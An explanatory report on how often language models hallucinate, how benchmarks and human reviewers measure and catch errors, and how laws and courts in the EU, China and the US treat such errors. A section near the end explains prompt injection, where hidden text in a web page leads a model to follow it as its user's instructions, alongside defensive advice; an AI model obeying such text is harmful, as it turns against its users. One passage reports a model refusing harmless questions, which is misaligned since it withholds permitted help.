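Argon leaves half of the questions without a full answer. Per 100 questions, it gives ten fewer right answers than Carbon and two or three fewer wrong ones. Argon is therefore the better choice only where a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as a right answer does good. Claude Opus 5.5 gives seven more right answers than Carbon but about 13 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only where a wrong answer does little harm. This can be the case in programming, because a programmer can run the code and discard what fails.

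### Falling toward zero, or levelling off?

When the test began, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues reported in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). That works out to 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That works out to 19 wrong answers per 100 questions, about 60% fewer than ten months earlier.

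The rate did not fall steadily. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it dropped from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra alone, while accuracy rose only modestly. Two months later, it rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. At Google, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, and Argon brought it down to 15% on the same version of the test. Jumps of this size in both directions suggest that the rate depends largely on how strongly a developer trains its model to admit ignorance. A curve drawn through such figures is therefore a poor guide to what is technically possible, though Argon's result shows that a rate of 4% can be achieved.

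Accuracy has risen more steadily. The best score was 39% in November 2025, and Artificial Analysis later recorded 57% for GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 68% on a harder set of questions. Accuracy and hallucination rate can also improve together. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, accuracy rose eight points and the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

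A test like this cannot show errors approaching zero, because its makers replace the questions that models have learned to answer. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models scored lower afterwards. A regulator comparing published scores from different years could mistake a change in the questions for a halt in progress.

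The revision also exposed a problem with measuring low error rates. Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% on the old questions to 4% on the new ones, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. The corrections may explain part of this difference. When the official answer is wrong, a correct response is counted as an error, and a few of these make up a much larger share of the recorded errors for a model that makes few real ones. A regulator that set a limit of 2% would need an answer key with an error rate far below 2%.

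Developers do not seem to have gamed this test by training on its public questions. Across 86 models, overall scores on the public questions and on the secret ones differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

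The researchers began by writing questions that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got wrong at least once in four tries. Four people then tried each question using only pen and paper, and the researchers kept it only if at least three of them solved it. They also wrote three variants of each question, changing names, wording or layout but not the logic. After discarding flawed items, they had 136 families of four questions, and each model attempted every question six times.

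On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap was wider for some other models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% on a single try but only 63% on the second measure, partly because it refused to answer a few harmless questions.

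A regulator needs the second figure because the first doesn't show how the errors are distributed. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have answered all 16 correctly in only 70% of families (0.978 to the power 16). It did so in 92.4%, which means that the errors were concentrated in a few families. A regulator can keep a model away from tasks it regularly fails, but can do little about errors that could occur on any task.

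The second figure also shows that passing a single test proves little. In most of the question families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it had trouble with only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. A regulator who tried one question from such a family would miss the problem three times out of four.

People would not necessarily do better. On the questions in the final test, a single person was right 91% of the time, less often than the five best models, and nobody had to answer the same question 16 times. The questions also make models look worse than they are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose ones that models had gotten wrong before.

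About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, mostly by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. These errors were also the hardest to reduce. Developers can let a model reason for longer before answering, which uses more computing. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its reliability on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55% to 98%, but its reliability on image tasks rose only from 67% to 70%.

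Newer models still improved on images. GPT-6 Astra was reliable on 74% of the image families, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks later, was reliable on 90%. Across the whole test, the share of families on which OpenAI's best model was unreliable fell from 16.6% to 7.6%. Two releases are too few to show where the decline will end, but they give no sign that it has stopped.

### Answering from documents

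Models could not use outside sources in either of these tests. Many chatbots now search for documents and base their answers on them, a method called retrieval. This makes them much more accurate on simple factual questions. In March 2025 OpenAI reported results on SimpleQA, a public set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its GPT-4o model answered 38% of them correctly from memory, while a version that searched the web answered 90% correctly.

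Google uses retrieval for the AI answers above its search results. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports a study by the AI company Oumi, which found that 85% of these answers were accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Oumi ran 4,326 searches, which is the number of questions in SimpleQA, so it probably tested simple facts rather than a sample of what people search for. The remaining 9% still matters at Google's scale, because it would mean 90,000 wrong answers per million.

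Retrieval helps less when the documents need interpretation. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on just over 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. One tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled the case behind it in 2022. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the mistake.

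Companies have since replaced those models several times. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal research tools and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on 200 questions. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialised tools but worse at citing suitable authorities. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the results do not show how much their tools had improved.

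Language models still score only 60% to 90% on professional tests in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The tests grade the work as a whole, so models lose points for incomplete answers as well as false ones. A newer test, which Artificial Analysis runs on 120 legal tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, is stricter about falsehoods. It gives no credit for work that contains a serious hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement.

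### Errors in medicine

Writing a medical note from a recorded consultation is a favourable task for a language model, because the recording contains all the facts it needs. In 2025 Elham Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 notes that a model had written from transcripts. They found 191 hallucinated sentences, or 1.5%. Notes averaged about 29 sentences, so there were roughly two hallucinations for every five notes. The doctors classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The rate varied with the model's instructions, and better instructions removed many of the major errors.

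Medical advice is harder because the model has to supply the facts itself. In August 2025 OpenAI reported inaccuracies in 1.6% of GPT-5's replies to a set of difficult health conversations, compared with 12.9% for o3, released four months earlier. These are the company's own figures, but a favourable choice of questions alone would not explain an eightfold fall.

Models can also cause harm by leaving things out, which counts of false statements miss. In *First, Do NOHARM* (December 2025), David Wu and colleagues gave 31 models 100 real cases in which a family doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The worst models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in 22% of cases. About three-quarters of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. A model trained to say less when it is unsure would make fewer false statements but might leave out more.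 The best models still did better on safety than the general doctors who attempted the same cases.

### Checking by a second system

In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, asking GPT-5 the same question twice and comparing the answers cut its wrong answers by about two-thirds. This method works only if the model's answers vary when it is wrong, and Kelly and colleagues found that the best models increasingly repeat the same wrong answer.

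| Four attempts at each easy question | All right | Some right, some wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.8% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |

Repeating each question and comparing the answers would expose most of the questions that Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, has trouble with. GPT-6.2 Astra gave a mix of right and wrong answers on very few questions. It was wrong all four times on five times as many, and comparing the answers would catch those only if the wrong answers differed.

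A different model could catch errors that the first repeats, if the two fail on different questions. If each model is wrong on 2% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 0.04%. If they fail on the same questions, the second model is useless as a checker. Real models seem to fall between these two cases. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although they mostly answered the other three correctly. Wu and colleagues found that several different models working together scored eight points higher on safety than one model alone, a real gain but far smaller than unrelated errors would allow.

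Models can also check people's work. At 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the company Penda Health, a model reviewed what clinicians entered during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Robert Korom and colleagues, working with OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits and reported in 2025 that clinicians who received the warnings made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not. Patients in the two groups did not report significantly different outcomes. The clinicians made every decision, so a false warning took some of their time but did not by itself change the treatment.

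### Whether people catch the errors that remain

Many proposals for managing hallucinations rely on a person to review the output, but experiments suggest that reviewers are easily swayed by it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

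Training does not remove the effect. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Those who saw ChatGPT advice with errors deliberately added scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who saw advice without the errors.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images of luggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. Karla Evans and colleagues found the same effect among radiologists in 2013. The radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a set of mammograms when half showed cancer, but 30% when the researchers slipped the same images into routine work, where cancer is rare.

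This offsets only part of the benefit of a better model. When tools became 50 times rarer in Wolfe's experiment, the number people missed per 100 bags fell by a factor of about 12, from 3.5 to 0.3. If chatbot reviewers behave the same way, a lower error rate still reduces the number of errors that reach the public, but by proportionally less than the error rate fell.

These experiments involved images, and checking text may be easier. A lawyer can look up every case a chatbot cites, which takes time but does not depend on noticing that something seems wrong. In a 2025 trial with 127 law students, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues found that work done using a tool with retrieval contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. Work done using o1-preview, a reasoning model without a legal database, contained more. Students worked faster with either tool than without AI on most tasks.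 The retrieval tool linked its claims to sources, which probably made them easier to check.

Another remedy, used in airport security, is to insert pictures of fake weapons into the x-ray images that screeners see. This makes weapons less rare and shows how many each screener misses. A hospital or law firm could plant known errors in a chatbot's output for the same reasons, and so measure the share of failures not caught instead of assuming it.

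### Which errors have proved reducible

Developers have made the most progress in reducing errors about simple, documented facts. Retrieval removes most of these errors, and its main drawbacks are the extra computing and the work of maintaining the documents. Longer reasoning, which also takes extra computing, has reduced errors nearly as much in arithmetic, sorting and other tasks with fixed rules.

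Developers can also reduce a model's guesses about facts it has not learned, although the model then gives fewer right answers. That loss is shrinking. Argon scored five points lower on accuracy than Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Carbon, released four weeks after Argon, recovered ten points with its hallucination rate still at 11%. Companies whose models still have rates of 50% or more could therefore probably lower them without making the models much less useful.

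There is less evidence of progress on misread sources and omissions. It takes an expert to notice that a ruling is outdated or a test is missing, because neither error contradicts the documents given to the model. Researchers last measured these errors in 2024 and 2025, on models that companies have since replaced, so a regulator cannot tell from those studies whether the errors are falling as fast as wrong answers to factual questions.

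## What current rules assume about language model errors

Legislators and judges have had to deal with language model errors without knowing how far developers can reduce them. Few of their rules specify whether developers can prevent the errors, but the wording usually implies an answer. A duty to reduce errors as far as technically feasible excuses a developer who can do no better, while a plain duty to be accurate does not. A ban on a particular use applies however rarely the model is wrong.

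### "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets accuracy requirements only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement or medical devices. These requirements do not apply to a general chatbot unless a company builds it into such a system.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must declare that level in the instructions. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, for instance by having a backup. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so a system that is wrong 10% of the time could comply if that rate is appropriate to its purpose and the provider declares it.

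A separate article deals with residual risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider has to do three things:

1. eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible";
2. add controls, where appropriate, for "risks that cannot be eliminated";
3. give users information and, where appropriate, training.

Suppose a model that summarises job applications sometimes invents a qualification. Article 9 begins with prevention, so the provider might first train the model to quote from the application. To limit the damage from any remaining errors, it might then add a program that checks each qualification against the original, and finally tell recruiters how often errors still get through. If the remaining risk is not "judged to be acceptable", the provider cannot lawfully sell the system for that use.

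For most high-risk uses the provider makes this judgement itself, and the authorities can check it later. The provider must also test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, which makes sense only if legislators expected some failures. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links acceptable residual risk to the older principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. In British workplace law, this means an employer must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Article 9 mentions technical feasibility but not cost, so courts may have to decide how much a provider must spend on reducing risk.

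One clause of Article 9 is more generous to developers, because it limits the article to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through design or technical information. Read literally, it imposes no duty for a failure that nobody could reduce or usefully warn about. The US Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *Union Electric*, where infeasibility was no excuse. The Article 9 clause probably excludes few risks in practice, because a warning can reduce most of them.

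The Act therefore requires only what engineers can already do, as American exhaust law did before 1970, and is not a technology-forcing standard. Its requirements can still get stricter as models improve. Once one company sells a model that rarely guesses, a competitor whose model often guesses will find it harder to argue that nothing better is feasible.

Neither article applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the compliance date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

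The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments, not to difficulty in reducing errors. Both had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The standards are supposed to help providers work out what "appropriate" means. Unlike the carmakers of the 1970s, AI providers got more than a year's delay without having to show that they had tried to comply.

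### China drops a demand for truth

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, China's internet regulator proposed much stricter rules. The table compares the draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

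| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | "shall be true and accurate" | Providers must take "effective measures" to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its accuracy | Providers must take effective measures to increase its accuracy |
| After a failure | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Stop illegal content promptly and correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
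| Activities covered | Research, development and use | Services offered to the public |

No language model in 2023 could have met the draft's first requirement. The three-month deadline was more realistic because it applied only to errors that someone had found. A developer could retrain a model to give one person's correct birthday, but this would do little to fix errors about other people, and the old error might return when a user worded the question differently.

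In *Full steam ahead*, the law firm Slaughter and May describes the change as a move from outcome-based to process-based requirements. A false answer was itself a breach under the draft, but under the final text a provider that has taken effective measures can comply even if its model still makes mistakes. This suggests that the regulator no longer expected anyone to guarantee true answers, although the final text also relaxed other rules to encourage the industry.

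The final text still prohibits "fake and harmful information" and content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. The rules are therefore more lenient about ordinary mistakes than political ones, although a language model produces both in the same way.

### Europe's data protection law and the excuse of impossibility

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and contains no special rule for language models. It requires personal data to be "accurate", and companies must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can also demand that companies correct false data about them.

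In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, used these rights against OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the data and said correction was not possible. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that noyb alleged several breaches of the GDPR.

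OpenAI's answer was technically plausible. A company can correct a customer database by changing one entry, but a language model has no entry for each person. Its answer about a birthday comes from billions of numbers that also produce its other answers. OpenAI could block replies that mentioned the complainant's name, but that would also have blocked true information about him.

Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, replied that "the technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around". She said nobody should use a system to generate data about people if it could not produce accurate results about them. Her argument resembles the Supreme Court's in *Union Electric*, but a company can have its chatbot answer "I don't know" when asked for the birthday, which is less drastic than shutting it down.

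Blocking names is a cruder version of the same remedy. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not complete a reply containing the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. He had threatened to sue after it falsely described him as having gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped expose the crime. The block kept ChatGPT from repeating the falsehood, but also from discussing the mayor or anyone else with his name.

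noyb's second complaint concerned a more serious error. As Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports, ChatGPT said that an innocent Norwegian man had killed two of his children and tried to kill a third. It mixed this story with true details, including his home town. noyb filed the complaint in Norway in March 2025. By October 2026 Ireland's data protection regulator was handling it, according to Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

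European data protection authorities had meanwhile set up a joint taskforce on ChatGPT. Its May 2024 report stated that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance" with the GDPR. The taskforce considered it useful to warn users about errors, but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024). It also noted that OpenAI directed people towards erasing their data when correcting it was not feasible "due to the technical complexity of ChatGPT" (quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*).

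National regulators have been more flexible. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, its conditions for lifting the ban allowed OpenAI to erase false data if correcting it was technically unfeasible. In a 2024 consultation, the UK's regulator argued that how accurate a model needs to be depends on its purpose. A model that helps people write fiction can invent things, but one that summarises customer complaints must be accurate. On this view, a developer can comply partly by telling people what the model is unsuitable for.

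Regulators have hardly enforced the strict reading. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) attributes the fine to other breaches, including training without a legal basis and a lack of age checks. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without immediately publishing its reasons. At that point no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. One reason may be that OpenAI opened an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, which made Ireland's regulator responsible for handling continuing breaches.

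Pressure changed the product even without a final decision. The Cross-Border Data Forum acknowledges that within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. OpenAI already knew how to do all of these, so the episode is weak evidence that similar pressure would produce a remedy nobody has found.

Courts might also decide that the GDPR does not apply to some hallucinations. Jansen asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and suggests that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The story about the Norwegian father would presumably count, because it looked like a factual report. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, so people can demand corrections to its output but not to the model. That December the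 European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said instead that regulators must examine each model individually.

The EU can also use the Digital Services Act. Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine under that act, with stricter duties to be met by the end of November. Such services must assess the risks they pose to society, including to public health and elections, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" steps to reduce them. This wording allows for some remaining risk, as the AI Act does.

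### Liability for a flaw that everyone knows about

A company can comply with every safety rule and still have to pay for the harm its product causes. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software as well as physical goods, even if they were not careless. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive includes a "state of the art" defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered" while the product was under its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not what the manufacturer knew. Member states can remove the defence for some products.

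The defence covers only defects that nobody could discover. Everyone in the industry knows that language models invent facts, so the defence does not cover hallucinations, even if nobody knows how to stop them.

In a 2001 English case under the previous directive, which had a similar defence, the judge, Michael Burton, ruled that the defence did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could detect it in the individual product. Blood transfusions had infected 114 people with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but at first had no test to find it in a particular bag. A developer that knows some of its model's answers will be false, but cannot predict which, is in much the same position as the blood service.

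The developer may have a better argument that the product is not defective in the first place. A product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Burton found that the public expected clean blood, because nobody had told patients about the risk. Chatbots, by contrast, routinely display warnings that they make mistakes. Burton also thought it irrelevant that the blood service could not have avoided the infections, but in 2016 another English judge disagreed in a case about an artificial hip. Courts could therefore find that an unavoidable and well-publicised error rate is not a defect.

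The directive also leaves out much of the harm hallucinations cause. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses, such as a lawyer's fine for citing an invented case. Under its preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court applied this idea to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Judges will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong medical advice is more like the newspaper's advice or a software fault.

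Other courts have disagreed about how much developers owe the people their models describe. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia dismissed a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The judge also noted that OpenAI warned users about errors and worked to reduce them, and said that making it pay merely because its model could err would be strict liability. That September a Hamburg court ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from repeating a false claim about how a campaign group was funded. Like the Chinese draft, the order required the company to prevent one known error from recurring.

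Businesses that use chatbots have found it harder to avoid responsibility. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because the chatbot on its website had wrongly told him he could claim a discount after his flight. The tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline can avoid such payments without improving the chatbot, for example by having it send customers to the page with the actual policy.

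### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois restricted the use of chatbots in mental health care without waiting for liability law or greater accuracy to make them safe enough. Since August 2025, state law has allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and, with the patient's consent, for tasks such as analysing session notes. They may not let it "make independent therapeutic decisions" or communicate directly with patients as a therapist. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

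The Illinois law contains no test that a chatbot could pass to be allowed to replace a therapist. Even if a model proved safer than most therapists, using it in place of one would remain illegal until legislators changed the law. The law therefore has the same effect as if the problem were assumed to be permanent, even though its supporters may believe only that today's chatbots are too dangerous.

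Other states passed milder laws in the same year. Nevada prohibited companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000. Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are not human, and limited advertising and the sale of users' data.

How much a ban would harm patients depends on what they would use instead and how well the chatbots work. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported a trial of a therapy chatbot with 210 adults. Symptoms among users with depression fell by 51% on average, considerably more than in a comparison group waiting for access. But the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, and the comparison group received no therapy, so the trial does not show that an unsupervised chatbot is as safe or effective as a therapist.

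Users can also get round the ban more easily than patients can get round the controls on thalidomide. Some makers of therapy apps blocked people in Illinois, while others kept operating there by describing their apps as wellness tools. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and anyone can still discuss depression with a general chatbot. If people who lose access to a specialised app turn to a general one with fewer safeguards, the ban could increase harm, much as Mexico City's driving ban encouraged households to buy old cars.

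### Invented cases in court

Most judges have responded to hallucinations by requiring lawyers to check their work rather than forbidding chatbots. In the 2023 case of the New York law firm, Judge Kevin Castel wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but lawyers remained responsible for the accuracy of what they filed. This rule does not require the model to improve, because it is meant to reduce the share of errors that go uncaught.

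A few judges went further. In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output against a traditional legal source. Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, banned the use of generative AI to prepare documents for his court. The Fifth Circuit appeals court proposed a certificate like Starr's but decided in 2024 not to adopt it. Lawyers already had a duty not to cite cases that do not exist, so the certificate would mainly have served as a reminder of that duty.

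Reminders and fines have not stopped invented material from reaching courts. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It listed about 120 decisions in May 2025 and more than 700 by that December. Models were improving over that period, so the increase probably reflects more use of chatbots and closer checking by judges and opposing lawyers. It is unclear from the database whether the share of filings with invented cases rose, because nobody knows how many people used chatbots without trouble.

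Judges have therefore imposed harsher penalties. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations. If fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The judges warned that lawyers who filed such material could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, criminal prosecution.

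Penalties work best on people who could lose a licence, but many of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves. Courts make the same mistake. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft rulings that the judges later withdrew because of serious errors. Instead of relying on penalties, a court could have a program look up every cited case. This would catch cases that do not exist, but not real cases that a chatbot has misdescribed.

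### Prompt injection: official advice to plan for failure

Government advice is most pessimistic about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre named only as David C advised organisations to assume that this flaw may never be fully fixed.

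His argument rests on a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also passes off data as instructions. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by sending data and instructions separately, so that the database never treats what a user types as a command. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the text it is supposed to analyse as one sequence, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some of the text as data and train the model to give it less authority, but the model may still follow instructions in that text.

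The claim applies only to current language models. David C writes that there is "a good chance" the flaw will never be properly mitigated, which leaves open the possibility that a different design would separate instructions from data.

The advice that follows is that designers should limit damage by using ordinary software, which does not depend on the model's judgement, to restrict what the whole system can do. For example, a model reading an email from a stranger should have no more power than the organisation would give that stranger. Staff should also keep records that would reveal suspicious activity. If the remaining risk is too high, the task "may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models).

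The case for such caution is stronger for attacks than for hallucinations. Attackers deliberately look for failures, so a low average failure rate is much less reassuring. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 questions may be good enough for most users. But if a defence fails against one in 1,000 attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

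OpenAI agrees about the flaw but is more hopeful about managing it. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it with scams (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). But it expected to "materially reduce real-world risk over time" by training an AI system to find weaknesses, which it would then fix quickly. Its browser also has a mode that works without the user's passwords and another that requires the user to confirm sensitive actions.

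Both predictions could be right, since a risk can fall for years without reaching zero, but the two positions differ on what to do in the meantime. OpenAI had already released a browser that acts on users' behalf, and had a commercial reason to think the remaining risk acceptable. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher interviewed by Nolan, doubted that the browser was worthwhile for ordinary users, because finding individual weaknesses does not change the design that produces them.

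Even a flaw with a known remedy can persist. David C recalls that security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010 because companies had built many websites without protection against it. He advises against using language models where a failure would be serious, but this advice is not binding, so it works only if organisations choose to follow it.

### Should the law require the truth?

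Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute think the existing rules require too little. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), they found only limited duties to tell the truth in EU law, mostly confined to particular sectors. They are concerned with "careless speech", meaning confident answers with small inaccuracies, misleading references or one-sided information. One such answer may do little harm, but they argue that billions could gradually degrade science, education and public debate.

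"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" proposes a legal duty on developers of both general and specialised chatbots to reduce careless speech. The proposal is based partly on duties that already bind scientists, teachers and librarians. It also draws on a 2013 German ruling about Google's autocomplete feature, which had linked a businessman's name with fraud and Scientology. Google had to act once it knew about the false association, even though an algorithm had produced it.

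The proposal by Wachter and colleagues is closer to a professional's duty of care than to a requirement that a model never err. A developer could do much to meet it by having the model show its sources and admit uncertainty. It is harder to decide what is true when experts disagree. Wachter and colleagues do not want a few companies to settle this privately, so they call for open and democratic processes. Those may work for broad policies, such as how a model should present a scientific controversy, but no public process could examine more than a tiny share of a model's answers.

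Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that accuracy is too narrow a target, though they do not oppose improving it. They warn of an "accuracy paradox" in which users trust a model more and check it less as it improves, so the remaining errors do more damage. The table tests this claim using the terms of the harm identity, holding the number of uses and the loss per error constant.

| Case | Error rate | Share not caught | Uncaught errors per 1,000 answers |
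|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Small improvement, much less checking | 6% | 90% | 54 |
| Large improvement, no checking | 1% | 100% | 10 |

The second case shows that the paradox is possible, but its effect is limited. Users who miss half of the errors can at worst double that share by missing all of them, so any improvement that cuts the model's error rate by more than half still reduces the number of errors they miss. More careful users need a larger improvement. If a lawyer who used to catch 95% of errors stops checking altogether, the error rate has to fall by more than 95% before fewer errors get through. The argument is therefore a good reason to maintain checks in law and medicine, but a weak reason not to require better models.

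Li and colleagues also point out that an answer can mislead without containing a false statement, by flattering the user or leaving out an opposing view. A maximum error rate would not catch this. They also worry that developers under pressure to be accurate will make models repeat mainstream opinions. Their evidence for this is less direct. In one experiment they cite, stories that people wrote with AI help were more alike than stories written without it, but the model was not under any accuracy requirement.

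Li and colleagues criticize the AI Act because Article 15 doesn't protect a person who asks a general chatbot about a health problem, although a wrong answer could do serious harm. Extra duties for the most powerful general models depend largely on the computing power used to train them, so a smaller model may face fewer duties even if it hallucinates more. Li and colleagues also note that the accompanying code of practice leaves hallucination off its list of major risks.

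In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang and Barocas (2025) favour regulating the uses of models and their effects instead of the models' technical properties. The same model can write a children's story, draft a contract or produce computer code, and how much a false statement matters depends on the use. A rule covering all three has to ignore the details that make an error harmful, so they expect it to be broad but shallow. On this view, judges who penalise invented citations are regulating at the right level, because they know what harm a false citation does and can identify who filed it.

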